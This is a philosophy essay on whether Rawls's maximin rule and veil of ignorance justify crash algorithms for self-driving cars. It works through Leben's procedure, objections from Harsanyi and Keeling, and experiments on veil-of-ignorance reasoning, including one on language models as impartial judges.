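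Scanlon now thinks it was a mistake to consider only the strongest objection on each side, because this ignores some people's reasons. He imagines a rescuer in a boat who can save either one stranger on a rock or several on another. The lone stranger's reason for wanting to be saved counterbalances that of one person in the group. The others' reasons remain, so the lone stranger cannot reasonably reject a principle that permits the rescuer to save the group. If the losses in the crash count as roughly equal, the passenger's objection to swerving likewise counterbalances one pedestrian's objection to braking, and three pedestrians' objections remain.

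But unlike the rescuer in the boat, who kills no one, a car that swerves into a wall kills its passenger. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Scanlon finds it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. It also quotes his suggestion that some principles nobody could reasonably reject may rule out killing one person to save others. Someone applying his theory would have to judge which case the swerve resembles more, and could not simply calculate the answer.

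Scanlon has also questioned whether a veil of ignorance adequately represents justification to other people. One reason for doubt is his distinction between choosing for oneself and choosing for everyone. A woman who is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian might reasonably prefer to live with cars that sacrifice their passengers to save larger groups. Her neighbour might just as reasonably prefer the opposite. Neither preference is enough to justify imposing the same arrangement on both of them, because that would deny one of them an option he or she had good reason to want. The distinction is easy to miss behind a veil, where each person considers only what would be best for himself, whoever he turns out to be. It matters in practice for whether every self-driving car should have the same "ethics settings", a question Nyholm (2018) discusses.

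## The three conditions for maximin, tested on a crash algorithm

In his procedure for self-driving cars, Leben adopted Rawls's assumption that self-interested people in the original position would use the maximin rule. But Rawls thought the rule suited the original position only because that situation meets three conditions, which he credited to the economist William Fellner's *Probability and Profit* (1965). An engineer who wants Rawls's support for using maximin in a crash would have to show that the crash meets them too.

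### When Rawls thought maximin reasonable

Each condition makes up for something that maximin leaves out. The rule ignores how likely outcomes are, so it suits a chooser who can't reliably estimate their probabilities. It also ignores everything above the worst outcomes, so the chooser should have little to gain beyond the minimum that the rule guarantees. And it rejects any option with a lower worst outcome, however good that option is otherwise, so the worst outcomes of the rejected options should be far below the guaranteed minimum and preferably intolerable.

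Rawls applied these conditions to a choice between his two principles of justice and the principle of average utility, under which institutions should maximize average well-being. Under the two principles, the people in the worst position still have the same basic liberties as everyone else and enough income to use them. Rawls considered this quite satisfactory. Under average utility, the worst position could be much lower. The principle might require restricting the religion of a small minority if a large majority gained enough from it, and a person behind the veil may belong to that minority. The person cannot estimate the odds of this either. He knows that conditions in his society are good enough for democracy, but not whether there is the political will for it. Rawls pointed out that Germany between 1870 and 1945 had an educated population and plenty of resources but lacked the will.

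In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls gave the unknown odds only a minor role, partly to stay out of disputes about the nature of probability. He thought intolerable alternatives justified maximin as long as the guaranteed minimum was reasonably satisfactory and the odds were at least partly unknown. He also called the rule a "useful heuristic device" that people in the original position could do without. It helps by making them ask which losses they could least accept.

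Rawls replied to the objection that such people would have to be obsessively cautious by saying that their caution comes from their role, not their temperament. They choose as trustees for citizens whose religion and aims they do not know. A responsible trustee would not risk a citizen's freedom of worship for a chance to raise that citizen's income when a satisfactory option protects that freedom. Rawls accepted that people sometimes cannot avoid risking their basic freedoms, but he argued that people in the original position can avoid it because the two principles are available to them.

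Rawls also argued from the difference between choosing and agreeing. A person can take a gamble while intending to escape the consequences if it goes badly. She cannot honestly agree to a principle in that spirit, because agreeing means undertaking to live with the result. People in the original position agree only once, and they must expect to uphold the principles for the rest of their lives, whatever position they turn out to occupy. Rawls called the difficulty of keeping such an agreement the "strains of commitment". Someone considering average utility knows that she might turn out to belong to a persecuted minority, so she should not agree to it if she doubts that she could accept that outcome.

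### The job in Chicago

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, applied maximin to an everyday choice. A woman in New York is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, which she would have to fly to because it starts the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of flying is a plane crash, so maximin requires her to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much she would prefer to work in Chicago. Harsanyi added that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

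Some rough figures show how extreme this is. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben mentions a year in which about 210 of three billion airline passengers died, or 7 in every 100 million. Suppose the woman thinks dying would be a million times as bad as missing the better job. Her expected loss from flying is then 1,000,000 × 0.00000007 = 0.07 times what the job is worth to her, so she stands to gain about fourteen times her expected loss.

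Her choice meets only one of Rawls's conditions. Dying in a plane crash is intolerable, but the odds are well known, and she could gain much more than the poor job offers. Harsanyi thought the example also counted against using maximin in the original position, since rational people there would want a rule that gives reasonable results in general. Rawls agreed that using maximin in every case would be irrational, but he thought a rule could be sensible in very unusual circumstances without being sensible in ordinary choices like hers.

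Harsanyi also maintained that maximin gives reasonable results only where it does as well, or almost as well, as maximising expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value weighted by its probability. Rawls left some room for this idea, since he was willing to represent citizens' interests by a utility curve that rises steeply up to the guaranteed minimum and is nearly flat above it. On such a curve, falling below the minimum is disastrous and gains above it add little, so the two methods tend to agree. Rawls denied only that this made him a utilitarian, because the curve represents what free and equal citizens need, not their pleasure or actual preferences.

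If maximin is a rule of thumb for situations like these, it is most useful to someone who lacks the probabilities for a fuller calculation, so it is less useful in a car that already has them.

### What the car calculates

Philosophical Disquisitions sets out Leben's 2017 procedure in enough detail to follow it through the crash with one passenger and four pedestrians:

1. List the people whom the choice affects.
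2. List the available actions.
3. Estimate each person's chance of survival under each action, and treat these chances as the payoffs.
4. Find the worst payoff for each action. Here it is the pedestrians' 0.05 if the car brakes and the passenger's 0.01 if it swerves. (Everyone else has 0.99.)
5. Take the action whose worst payoff is best, which here is braking.
6. If the worst payoffs are equal, set the tied figures aside and compare the next worst. If there is nothing left to compare, choose at random.

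In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben revised the last step. He explained that his earlier paper had mistakenly set aside every figure equal to the tied value, a version he now calls Maximin+. Suppose three people would receive 1, 2 and 2 under one action, and 1, 1 and 2 under another. The first action is better for one person and worse for no one, but Maximin+ removes all the 1s, then all the 2s, and ends in a random choice. Leben adopted leximin because it removes only a single 1 from each side, then compares 2 with 1 and selects the better action.

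The revision matters when one person and five others would have exactly the same low chance of survival. Maximin+ chooses between them at random, whereas leximin saves the five. The revision does not change the result in the crash, where 0.05 and 0.01 are not tied. Even a very small difference between the lowest chances prevents the number of people from affecting the decision. If the lowest chances were tied at exactly 0.05, the car would swerve under leximin, but if the passenger's chance were 0.0499, it would brake and hit four people.

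The book also changes what the payoffs measure. Leben now subtracts each person's condition before the action from their expected condition afterwards, so the procedure minimises the largest loss instead of maximising the worst final position. In one example, one person has a health score of 90 and five others have 5. One action would put all six people at 30, and another would put the healthy person at 99 and the others at 10. Maximin applied to the final scores selects the first action. Leben's revised procedure selects the second, because it raises everyone's score by at least 5 points, while the first lowers the healthy person's score by 60.

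The car in our example brakes under either version, since the passenger would lose slightly more from a swerve than each pedestrian would from braking. But the change moves the procedure further from Rawls, whose difference principle gives no special protection to what people happened to have before.

### Does the crash meet the conditions?

Rawls counted a situation as one of risk, not uncertainty, if there is objective evidence for the probabilities, such as relative frequencies or actuarial tables. Leben proposes to use this kind of evidence. If records showed that 1 in 100 people of similar age and size survived one sort of collision and 95 in 100 survived another, a computer could assign survival probabilities of 0.01 and 0.95. The car therefore faces risk by Rawls's definition. Leben's procedure could not get past its third step without these figures.

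A maximin rule that ignored probabilities would be no help in the crash. Any of the five people might die whichever way the car goes, even those with a 0.99 chance of survival, so the worst outcome is death under both actions. Leben's procedure avoids this tie by using probabilities to work out how each person would fare, then using maximin to compare the people.

The chooser behind the veil still does not know which of the five he is. Leben argues that the veil should also hide how many people are in each position. He calls this a "thick" veil, although it is much thinner than Rawls's. He illustrates it with a choice between giving six people 10 units each and giving one of them 120 and the rest nothing. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six can expect 20 units from the unequal split and 10 from the equal one. But if the chooser doesn't know whether five people or five million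 would get nothing, he cannot calculate his odds, and Leben thinks he should choose equal shares.

Leben hides the numbers because complete anonymity gives everyone the same interests. But five people who know that four of them are pedestrians, and nothing else about themselves, already have the same interests. Hiding the numbers also removes the information they need to choose. If *q* is the chooser's chance of being a pedestrian, his chance of survival is 0.99 − 0.94*q* if the car brakes and 0.01 + 0.98*q* if it swerves. Braking is better for him if *q* is below about 0.51, and swerving is better if it is above that, so someone with no idea what *q* is has almost no reason to prefer either. Counting the people would settle the choice, and the car has to count them anyway to break ties.

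Rawls also stipulates that the people in his original position are ignorant, and he admitted that this stipulation needed more justification. The other two conditions, which he considered more important, are a better test of whether maximin applies to the crash.

Braking guarantees everybody at least a 0.05 chance of survival. This is hardly a satisfactory minimum, whereas the guaranteed minimum in Rawls's argument includes full civil rights and an adequate income. There is also a great deal to gain beyond the car's minimum, since a pedestrian's chance of survival would rise to 0.99 if the car swerved.

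The worst outcome of the rejected option must also be far worse than the worst outcome of the chosen one. If the car swerves, about 99 in every 100 people in the passenger's position would die, compared with 95 in every 100 in the pedestrians' position if it brakes. Both results are intolerable, so maximin does not protect anybody from an intolerable result here. Rawls's argument needs a threshold at which prospects become acceptable, and there is none between a 0.01 and a 0.05 chance of survival, even though the second is five times the first.

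The strains of commitment do not favour braking either. Under either rule, whoever loses will probably die, and a pedestrian would find this as hard to accept as the passenger would. Rawls wrote that if people could not accept any of the options in good faith, the original position would not be "well posed". The crash may be such a case. Perhaps people could agree in good faith to a rule for cars years before any crash, knowing they would probably never be in one. But then they would be judging how the rule affects their chances over a lifetime of travel, not comparing 0.05 with 0.01.

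Rawls's point about trustees has a similar difficulty. A trustee for the pedestrians would refuse to let the car brake, and a trustee for the passenger would refuse to let it swerve. The engineer is responsible for all five people and has no cautious option, because either choice puts someone's life in great danger.

### Keeling's criticism and Leben's defence

Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that there is reason to reject Leben's answer. One objection is that a probability of survival is not obviously a primary good, although Keeling accepts that survival is. A pedestrian who had a 0.05 chance of survival and died received none of that good. On this account, the people behind Leben's veil are comparing gambles over a primary good, whereas those behind Rawls's are comparing ways of distributing such goods.

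Leben treats life and health as primary goods because people need them to pursue almost anything else. He uses the chance of survival as a stand-in for health, partly because large databases of fatal collisions exist. That is a good practical reason to measure survival chances, but it does not show that a person can rely on a small chance of surviving the way a citizen can rely on an income or a legal right.

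Keeling also uses an assumption from expected utility theory called the Archimedean property. Suppose that outcome *C* is better than *B*, and *B* is better than *A*. The property implies that there is some probability *ε*, greater than zero but possibly tiny, for which

an *ε* chance of *A* and a 1 − *ε* chance of *C* is better than *B* for certain.

In Harsanyi's example, *A* is dying in a plane crash, *B* is the poor job and *C* is the excellent one. A woman with ordinary preferences will fly if the danger, *ε*, is small enough. Someone following maximin will not fly at any *ε* above zero. Harsanyi made the same complaint less formally when he called it extremely irrational to let very unlikely misfortunes determine everything one does. Every car journey exchanges a risk of death for a lesser good. A defender of maximin could hold that nobody should make such an exchange at any odds, but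 an engineer who agreed could not allow the cars to be driven at all.

Leben avoids some of these results by giving people a say. In *Ethics for Robots*, he imagines a robot shop assistant that refuses to sell cigarettes because they would slightly reduce the customer's chance of survival. He thinks this would be a mistake, because an informed adult's stated preferences should replace the machine's default values. For the same reason, he has no moral objection to people accepting the small risk of flying. But he acknowledges that a car will almost never have time to consult anybody before a collision, so in a crash it has to rely on its default values.

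According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben considered several objections in the 2017 paper. One was that chances of survival don't account for how many years people have left to live. He replied that the car could use quality-adjusted life years, a health care measure that combines the length and quality of a life. But the car would need to know everyone's score before the crash, and the surveillance this required would have its own drawbacks.

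Another objection was that the procedure rewards people for being vulnerable. Suppose the passenger buys a better airbag, which raises his chance of surviving a collision with the wall from 0.01 to 0.06. The worst chance in a swerve is now the passenger's 0.06, which is better than the pedestrians' 0.05, so the car swerves. Because of the airbag, his chance of surviving this crash has fallen from 0.99 to 0.06. Leben answered that such dilemmas are rare and that safety equipment helps in all other crashes. He is probably right that few people would throw away their airbags, but this is still an odd result for a safety procedure.

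Leben also replied to the complaint that his procedure lets more people die. He said that any moral rule will have counterintuitive results if followed consistently, and that his seems less strange from behind a thick veil. The first point would excuse almost any rule, and the second depends on the veil hiding how many people are on each side.

Leben offers a more ambitious defence in *Ethics for Robots* that does not depend on Rawls's three conditions. He thinks moral intuitions evolved because they helped self-interested creatures cooperate, and that moral theories are attempts, sometimes unconscious, to solve the problem of cooperation in a general way. He therefore judges a theory by whether it produces cooperation, and treats the veil and the maximin rule as tools for producing it.

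Suppose two traders gain 3 each if both are honest, but if one cheats, the cheat gains 10 and the other gets nothing. A rule that maximises the total favours cheating, because the total is then 10 rather than 6. Maximin favours honesty, because the worse-off trader then gets 3 rather than 0. Leben argues that utilitarianism fails in some cooperation problems and libertarianism in others, while leximin succeeds in all of them.

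The traders have something to gain by cooperating, but the people in the crash do not. Leben judges success by Pareto-optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Braking and swerving both qualify, because swerving would be worse for the passenger and braking would be worse for the pedestrians. Pareto-optimality, the test Leben used to replace Maximin+ with leximin, therefore does not determine whether the car should brake or swerve.

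Leben describes moral dilemmas as non-cooperative and says his theory extends to them from cooperation problems. But one could accept everything he says about the traders and extend the theory differently, for instance by using leximin where people can cooperate and saving the most lives where they can't. A rule's success in trade is therefore fairly weak evidence that it is right for a collision.

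Leben's more recent work is mostly about other kinds of decisions. *AI Fairness* develops a theory of justice for AI models used in areas such as employment, lending, education and criminal justice. Miller's *In AI Fairness, Derek Leben Proposes a Theory of Algorithmic Justice* reports that Leben again draws on Rawls. Bridging the Gaps' *AI Fairness* (2025) says that the book also examines the trade-offs between competing measures of fairness. Jobs, loans and education are much closer to the goods that Rawls discussed than survival chances are. A theory that works for them would not make a 0.05 chance of survival an acceptable minimum on the road.

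### A crash where maximin makes sense

However, a single decision can meet all three of Rawls's conditions. Imagine a self-driving car with two passengers on a temporary road through roadworks. A van stops suddenly in front of it. If the car brakes, it will hit the van at low speed, bruising the passengers and the van driver. If it swerves, it will miss the van but go through a roadside canvas screen. The space behind the screen may be empty, or people may be working there. The car's sensors cannot detect what is behind the canvas, its map is older than the roadworks, and nobody has kept records of what is usually behind such screens.

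| | The space is empty | People are working there |
|---|---|---|
| **Brake** | Three people have bruises | Three people have bruises |
| **Swerve** | Nobody is hurt | One or more people may die |

Under maximin, the car brakes, and this seems right. There is no good evidence about the odds. The worst result of braking is bruises, which heal, so the guaranteed minimum is acceptable. Swerving could at best avoid those bruises, and at worst it would kill someone. The strains of commitment are also light, because we can reasonably expect people with bruises to stand by a rule that prevented something much worse.

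Harsanyi's method would very probably give the same answer. Suppose one death is as bad as 3,000 cases of bruising. Braking causes three cases, so swerving has less expected harm only if the chance of killing someone is below 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. To prefer swerving, a person assigning probabilities on very little evidence would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that it would kill nobody. Maximin is a useful shortcut here because it gives the answer without requiring the probabilities.

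Leben's procedure also uses maximin, but it is less suitable here because it begins with a list of the people affected and their chances of survival, and the car does not know whether anybody is behind the screen. Leben suggests using default values when information is missing, such as the average number of people in a vehicle, but here that would replace unknown odds with a guess. Since bruises hardly affect anyone's chance of survival, a guess that such spaces are nearly always empty could send the car through the screen.

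The case for maximin disappears if we change a few details. If an up-to-date map showed that the space was a locked, empty yard, the chance of hitting anyone might be one in ten million, and braking would be like turning down the job in Chicago. If braking would probably kill all three people, the guaranteed minimum would no longer be acceptable, and the unknown danger behind the screen might be worth risking. Neither change makes the decision larger or longer-lasting. The conditions depend on what the chooser knows and what is at stake, so they can hold even when he isn't designing a society.

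The difference principle is no more relevant to the screen than it was to the original crash. When Rawls defended the principle in 2001, he compared it with a rival that kept the basic liberties, fair opportunities and a guaranteed minimum income, but otherwise maximised average utility. Because this rival already ruled out intolerable results, he did not use the maximin rule in the comparison.

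## Using the veil of ignorance without maximin

A person can accept the veil of ignorance and reject maximin, the rule Rawls gave the people behind it. Harsanyi rejected maximin but thought the original position was a powerful way to clarify moral questions. He had used the same idea in papers from 1953 and 1955, before Rawls first wrote about it.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's chooser assumes that he is equally likely to be each of the people affected, and takes the option with the highest expected utility. In the crash with one passenger and four pedestrians, he has a one in five chance of being the passenger and a four in five chance of being a pedestrian. If survival is all that matters to him, he compares his overall chances:

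- Brake: 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.238
- Swerve: 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.794

He wants the car to swerve, whereas Leben's maximin procedure makes it brake. Multiplying each figure by five gives the expected number of survivors, so a chooser of this kind always wants the car to save as many people as it can.

Harsanyi's case of one dose and two patients is similar. Both patients have pneumonia and will die without an antibiotic. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi thought the difference principle would require giving the drug to the cancer patient, as the less fortunate of the two, and that common sense would favor the other. If the healthy patient would gain forty years and the cancer patient six months, someone with an equal chance of being either can expect twenty years if the doctor treats the healthy patient and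 three months if she treats the cancer patient. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, an article on public attitudes to rationing in neonatal intensive care, describes how Singer and colleagues applied equal-chance reasoning to two people who need a treatment that only one can have.

In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White discuss a proposal by Gogoll and Müller that applies this reasoning to driverless cars. If owners could choose their own settings, each would be safer with a car that put its occupants first, whatever other owners chose. But if everyone chose that setting, everyone would be worse off than if all cars minimised harm. Gogoll and Müller therefore want one compulsory setting. They argue that a person who cannot know his position in a future accident should treat every position as equally likely and then choose to minimise harm.

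Harsanyi imposed the equal chances as a moral requirement, while Gogoll and Müller treat them as a result of people's actual ignorance. Their approach is less secure, because people know something about their own habits. A woman who drives to work every day and hardly ever walks can be fairly sure that she is more likely to be a passenger than a pedestrian, so she may be safer with a car that brakes. Harsanyi can reply that she must set this knowledge aside to judge fairly.

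### Why caution does not restore braking

One might expect a more cautious person behind the veil to go back to braking. Economists call someone risk-averse if each extra unit of a good adds less to his utility than the one before. Suppose a man's utility from money is the square root of the amount in pounds. An even chance of £100 or nothing then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, while £30 for certain has about 5.5, so he takes the £30.

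This kind of caution has no effect when there are only two outcomes. If living has utility *L* and dying has utility *D*, a person whose chance of survival is *p* has an expected utility of

*pL* + (1 − *p*)*D* = *D* + *p*(*L* − *D*).

This is linear in *p*, so as long as he prefers living to dying, a 0.794 chance of survival is better for him than a 0.238 chance. The more he dreads death, the larger *L* − *D* is, and the larger the advantage of swerving.

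The result could change if a chooser thought it worse to be killed by a car he had trusted to carry him than by one he had stepped in front of. But braking would have the higher expected utility only if he considered dying as the passenger more than 3.8 times as bad as dying as a pedestrian.

A deeper objection is that the calculation treats what happens to five people as one person's gamble. Nobody in the crash has a 0.794 chance of survival. If the car swerves, the passenger has a chance of 0.01 and each pedestrian has 0.99, and the pedestrians' better odds don't help the passenger. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, defend Rawls on related grounds against Johan Gustafsson, who argued that people behind the veil would not choose the difference principle. In their view, his models assume that what is rational for an individual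 is also rational for a group, which begs the question in favour of utilitarianism. They add that fairness comes before rationality in the original position.

Rawls's arguments concern the basic structure of society, and they don't imply that a car should brake. But someone who wants the car to swerve needs a reason to treat the passenger's death as a fair loss in a gamble she never took. The veil ensures only that the chooser gives her the same weight as everyone else.

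### A veil for machine learning

Risk aversion matters more when a good comes in amounts. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, used it to evaluate algorithms that make predictions about people, such as what salary they should earn. The person training the algorithm imagines being one of the people it will assess, without knowing which. Each person receives a benefit, *b*, which is higher the more favourable the prediction is compared with what he or she deserves. For *n* people, the measure of fairness is

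(*b*₁^α + *b*₂^α + … + *b*ₙ^α)/*n*, with α between 0 and 1.

This is the expected utility of a risk-averse person who is equally likely to be anyone assessed. A smaller α means greater risk aversion. Heidari and colleagues illustrate the idea with some invented models, three of which appear here with the measure calculated for α = 0.5:

| Model | Benefits to five people | Average | Lowest | Measure |
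|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.884 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.996 |

Model A does better than model B because it distributes the same total more equally. Model D does best, although maximin would select A because the worst-off person gets 0.02 less under D. A slightly lower minimum can be worth accepting if everyone else gains a good deal.

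The algorithm minimises prediction errors while keeping the measure above a level the designer sets. Heidari and colleagues tried this on two data sets, one on crime in different communities and the other, COMPAS, on criminal defendants. For the defendants, they set the benefit at 0 for someone wrongly denied the favourable prediction, 1 for someone predicted correctly and 1.5 for someone wrongly given the favourable prediction. Raising the required level made benefits more equal and narrowed the differences in error rates between groups, but made the predictions less accurate.

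We can put survival chances into the same formula. With α = 0.5, braking scores about 0.38 and swerving about 0.82, and swerving scores higher for every α between 0 and 1. Heidari and colleagues note that a version of the measure with negative α approaches leximin as α falls towards minus infinity, so braking eventually ranks higher. In our crash, it does so when α is below about −0.82. The measure therefore gives a continuous scale between Harsanyi's answer and Leben's, and braking requires a much stronger aversion to low chances than any in the range Heidari and colleagues studied.

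Such an aversion is also hard to explain as self-interest. At α = −1, a chooser would prefer a 0.1 chance of survival to a coin toss between a 0.05 chance and a 0.99 chance, even though the coin toss gives a 0.52 chance overall. Anyone who simply wanted to live would choose the coin toss. A person might still prefer the 0.1 if it gave two people equal chances, but that preference adds a concern for equality that does not come from the veil or self-interest.

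### What people choose behind a veil

In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants to test how this reasoning affects moral judgments. Some participants first said what they would want for themselves in a dilemma if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected, then made a moral judgment about the ordinary version. They were more likely than the others to favour the option that did the most good. The cases included a medical dilemma, a real choice between two charities and a policy question about driverless cars.

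*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the driverless-car experiments, with 735 participants. A car could either hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. People in the veil group imagined a one in ten chance of being the passenger and a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian. People in the comparison group imagined the reverse odds, so they also considered both positions and did similar arithmetic, but they didn't give each person equal weight. The veil group was more favourable to cars programmed to minimise deaths, which suggests that the effect came from impartiality rather than arithmetic.

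The main subject of the 2021 paper was a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old patient arrived first and a 25-year-old arrived moments later. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80, so the older patient would gain 15 years and the younger one 55. Participants said whether the doctor could acceptably give it to the younger patient. In a first study with 414 participants, 66 per cent of those who had done the veil exercise said yes, compared with 53 per cent of those who had not. The second study analysed 1,256 people and had enough older participants to compare ages:

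| Age of participant | Said yes without the veil exercise | Said yes after the veil exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |
| All | 53% | 61% |

The exercise made little difference to young people but almost doubled the proportion of older people who said yes. Only 37 people aged 60 or over remained in the veil group, so the last figure for that age group is imprecise. More people in the veil group failed the comprehension questions, but Huang and colleagues found much the same pattern when they included everyone.

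These dilemmas do not separate equal-chance reasoning from maximin, so the results do not support Harsanyi against Rawls. If the older patient gets the ventilator, somebody dies at 25, whereas the earliest death is at 65 if the younger one gets it. A maximin chooser comparing whole lives would therefore give it to the younger patient, as Harsanyi would. In the car dilemma, somebody dies either way, so the worst outcomes are tied, and leximin breaks the tie by saving the nine. Leben's car would also swerve. The participants were choosing between saving more life and some other moral idea, such as "first come, first served".

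Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, did set the worst-off against the total. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies of a game about harvesting trees. Each participant was in a group of four, with fields of unequal quality, and chose a principle for an AI assistant. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which helped the players with the best fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. Participants in the veil group chose before learning which field they had. (The other three players were really computer programs, and only the participants in the fourth study knew this.)

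Most people behind the veil chose the principle of helping the disadvantaged. In the second study, which had 890 participants, the odds of choosing this principle were 2.6 times as high in the veil group as among people who knew their position. The other studies had similar results, except the fifth, in which the researchers called the options only "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no clear effect.

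The researchers then gave participants a new position and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to lose by that choice. Among them, 66 per cent of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choices predicted what they had chosen much better than their attitude to risk did.

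A self-interested person with an equal chance of getting each field would have chosen the principle that produced the most trees, unless they were quite risk-averse. Many participants evidently did not reason that way. But they could earn at most £1.50 from their harvest, and people may be more willing to give up part of a small bonus for fairness than part of their chance of survival.

Another experiment points in the same direction without using a veil. PNAS Nexus' *What guides moral decision-making* describes how 52 volunteers at a South Korean university decided who should hold a hand in ice water. They could assign a long period to one person or a shorter period to each of three or four people, which added up to more time. Most spared the single person, adding an average of 68 seconds to the total. This need not count against Harsanyi, because the second minute in ice water may be worse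 than the first, so two people who each endure one minute could suffer less in total than one person who endures two.

### What the experiments can justify

*Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, by Greene, Huang and Bazerman, argues that its findings support consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. The support is limited because the study's instructions already contained much of Harsanyi's theory. They asked participants to consider only their own interests and gave them equal odds of being each person. Somebody with a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian unsurprisingly wants the car to spare pedestrians. Rawls rejected those instructions, and a survey of people who followed them cannot show that he was wrong to reject them.

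Weidinger and colleagues accept that evidence of this kind cannot settle which principles are right, and Huang and colleagues make much the same point about ventilators. Still, if a hospital worries that the older members of its ethics committee will favour older patients, the ventilator study gives it some reason to try the veil of ignorance exercise. Weidinger and colleagues also found that people tend to stand by what they chose behind the veil, which is useful to know when choosing a rule they will have to live with.

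However, removing a bias is an improvement only if it doesn't also remove something important. Jurors might decide a theft case by supposing that they have an equal chance of being the defendant or the shopkeeper. They would then be impartial, but if they compared only how much each person stood to lose, they would never need to ask whether the defendant stole anything. So we need to know what a veil should hide before we can count a change in people's judgments as an improvement.

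### Language models as veiled judges

Participants in these experiments can only imagine not knowing who they are. In the draft paper *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that a large language model might come closer to the original position because it has no class, race, gender or childhood of its own. Rawls sought impartiality by removing identities, whereas the model's training text comes from people with many different identities. Neuman calls this a "view from everywhere".

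Neuman proposes to test the idea by giving a model the same problem under several conditions. In one, it receives no identity. In others, the researcher tells it that it is rich, poor, an employer or a worker, or that it does not know which position it will occupy. In another, the model has a stated equal chance of being each person, which matters because Harsanyi's reasoning and Rawls's may then lead to different policies. Neuman would also invent groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, so that the model could not rely on what people usually write about familiar groups. In the abstract, he promises data comparing people with models, but the draft describes the tests without reporting any results.

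Neuman points out that a model whose answer sounds impartial might only be averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the views of educated professionals or using phrases that its developers rewarded. He would give models only an advisory role, and says that their recommendation cannot make a distribution legitimate.

Having no position is also different from not knowing one's position. Harsanyi's chooser cares what happens to the pedestrians because he may be one of them. A language model will never be in the road, and its lack of a personal stake gives it no reason to care about anyone there. Any concern in its answers has to come from its training or its instructions. If it is instructed to assume equal chances and choose the best chance of survival, the answer to our crash is the option with a 0.794 chance over the one with 0.238, a calculation that doesn't require a language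 model. Whether those instructions are right is a moral question, and Neuman agrees that no amount of text can settle such questions.

### Who belongs behind the veil

Rawls's original position represents everyone in a society, but someone who uses a veil of ignorance for a single decision has to choose whom to include. When Heidari and colleagues applied their measure to criminal defendants, they put the defendants behind the veil. Taken alone, the measure is highest if every defendant receives the favourable prediction. But people the algorithm never assesses also have an interest in how it works. Some may become victims of crime if a favourable prediction is wrong, and taxpayers pay to imprison people who would not have reoffended.

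Including people whom the crash can't affect doesn't change which choice is better. Suppose we add 95 shoppers across the street who are safe whatever the car does. The chooser now has only a 4 in 100 chance of being one of the pedestrians, and the advantage of swerving falls from 0.556 to about 0.028, but swerving is still better. One of Heidari and colleagues' formal requirements for measures of social welfare is that people whose benefits stay the same should not affect the ranking.

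Leaving out someone the choice does affect is more serious. Suppose the wall is the front of a café, and swerving would reduce three customers' chances of survival from 1 to 0.05 each. The expected number of survivors would fall by 2.85 among the customers, slightly more than the 2.78 that swerving gains among the original five, so Harsanyi's chooser would want the car to brake once the customers are included.

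Physical danger gives the programmer a fairly clear test for whom to include, but with less direct effects it is harder to know where to stop. The passenger may have children who depend on her, and news of the crash may make other people afraid to cross the road or to buy a driverless car. These people do not know which crash will affect them, and most of them care about how such cars behave in general. A veil that included them all would cover more than one event.

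### Who was already in danger

Even if everybody affected is behind the veil, the equal-chance calculation leaves out how they came to be affected. Hübner and White compare Gogoll and Müller's argument to John Harris's thought experiment, the "survival lottery". Whenever two or more patients need transplants and no organs are available, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person for the organs. If this saves two patients, someone with an equal chance of being any of the three has a two in three chance of survival with the lottery and one in three without it. Most people still think the lottery is plainly wrong.

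By the same calculation, a car should drive into a person on the pavement whenever this would save two people on the road. Hübner and White argue that cars should give special protection to people not involved in the danger, and they offer two ways to define this group.

One draws on the philosopher Philippa Foot, who distinguished the right not to be harmed from the right to be helped. A doctor may give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a little rather than to one who needs it all, but he may not kill one patient to provide organs for five. On this view, anyone who would be unharmed if the car took no action is uninvolved.

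The other draws on Judith Jarvis Thomson, who looked at people's particular claims. In her example, a runaway trolley threatens five railway workers, and the mayor can divert it towards one person having a picnic. The workers knew about the danger and received extra pay for it, while the mayor had invited the picnicker and promised that the place was safe. Thomson thinks the picnicker has the stronger claim. On this view, someone is uninvolved if, for example, she could reasonably expect to be safe where she was and had not chosen to take part in traffic.

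The two definitions can lead to different decisions in our crash. If the car carries on, it will hit the pedestrians and the passenger will be unharmed. Read literally, the first definition therefore makes her uninvolved, and the car may not drive her into a wall to save the others. Under the second definition, she and the pedestrians are all involved because they are all taking part in traffic. Nobody has special protection, so the car should minimise harm and swerve. Hübner and White do not choose between the definitions, and they think everyone already on the road may count as involved under either.

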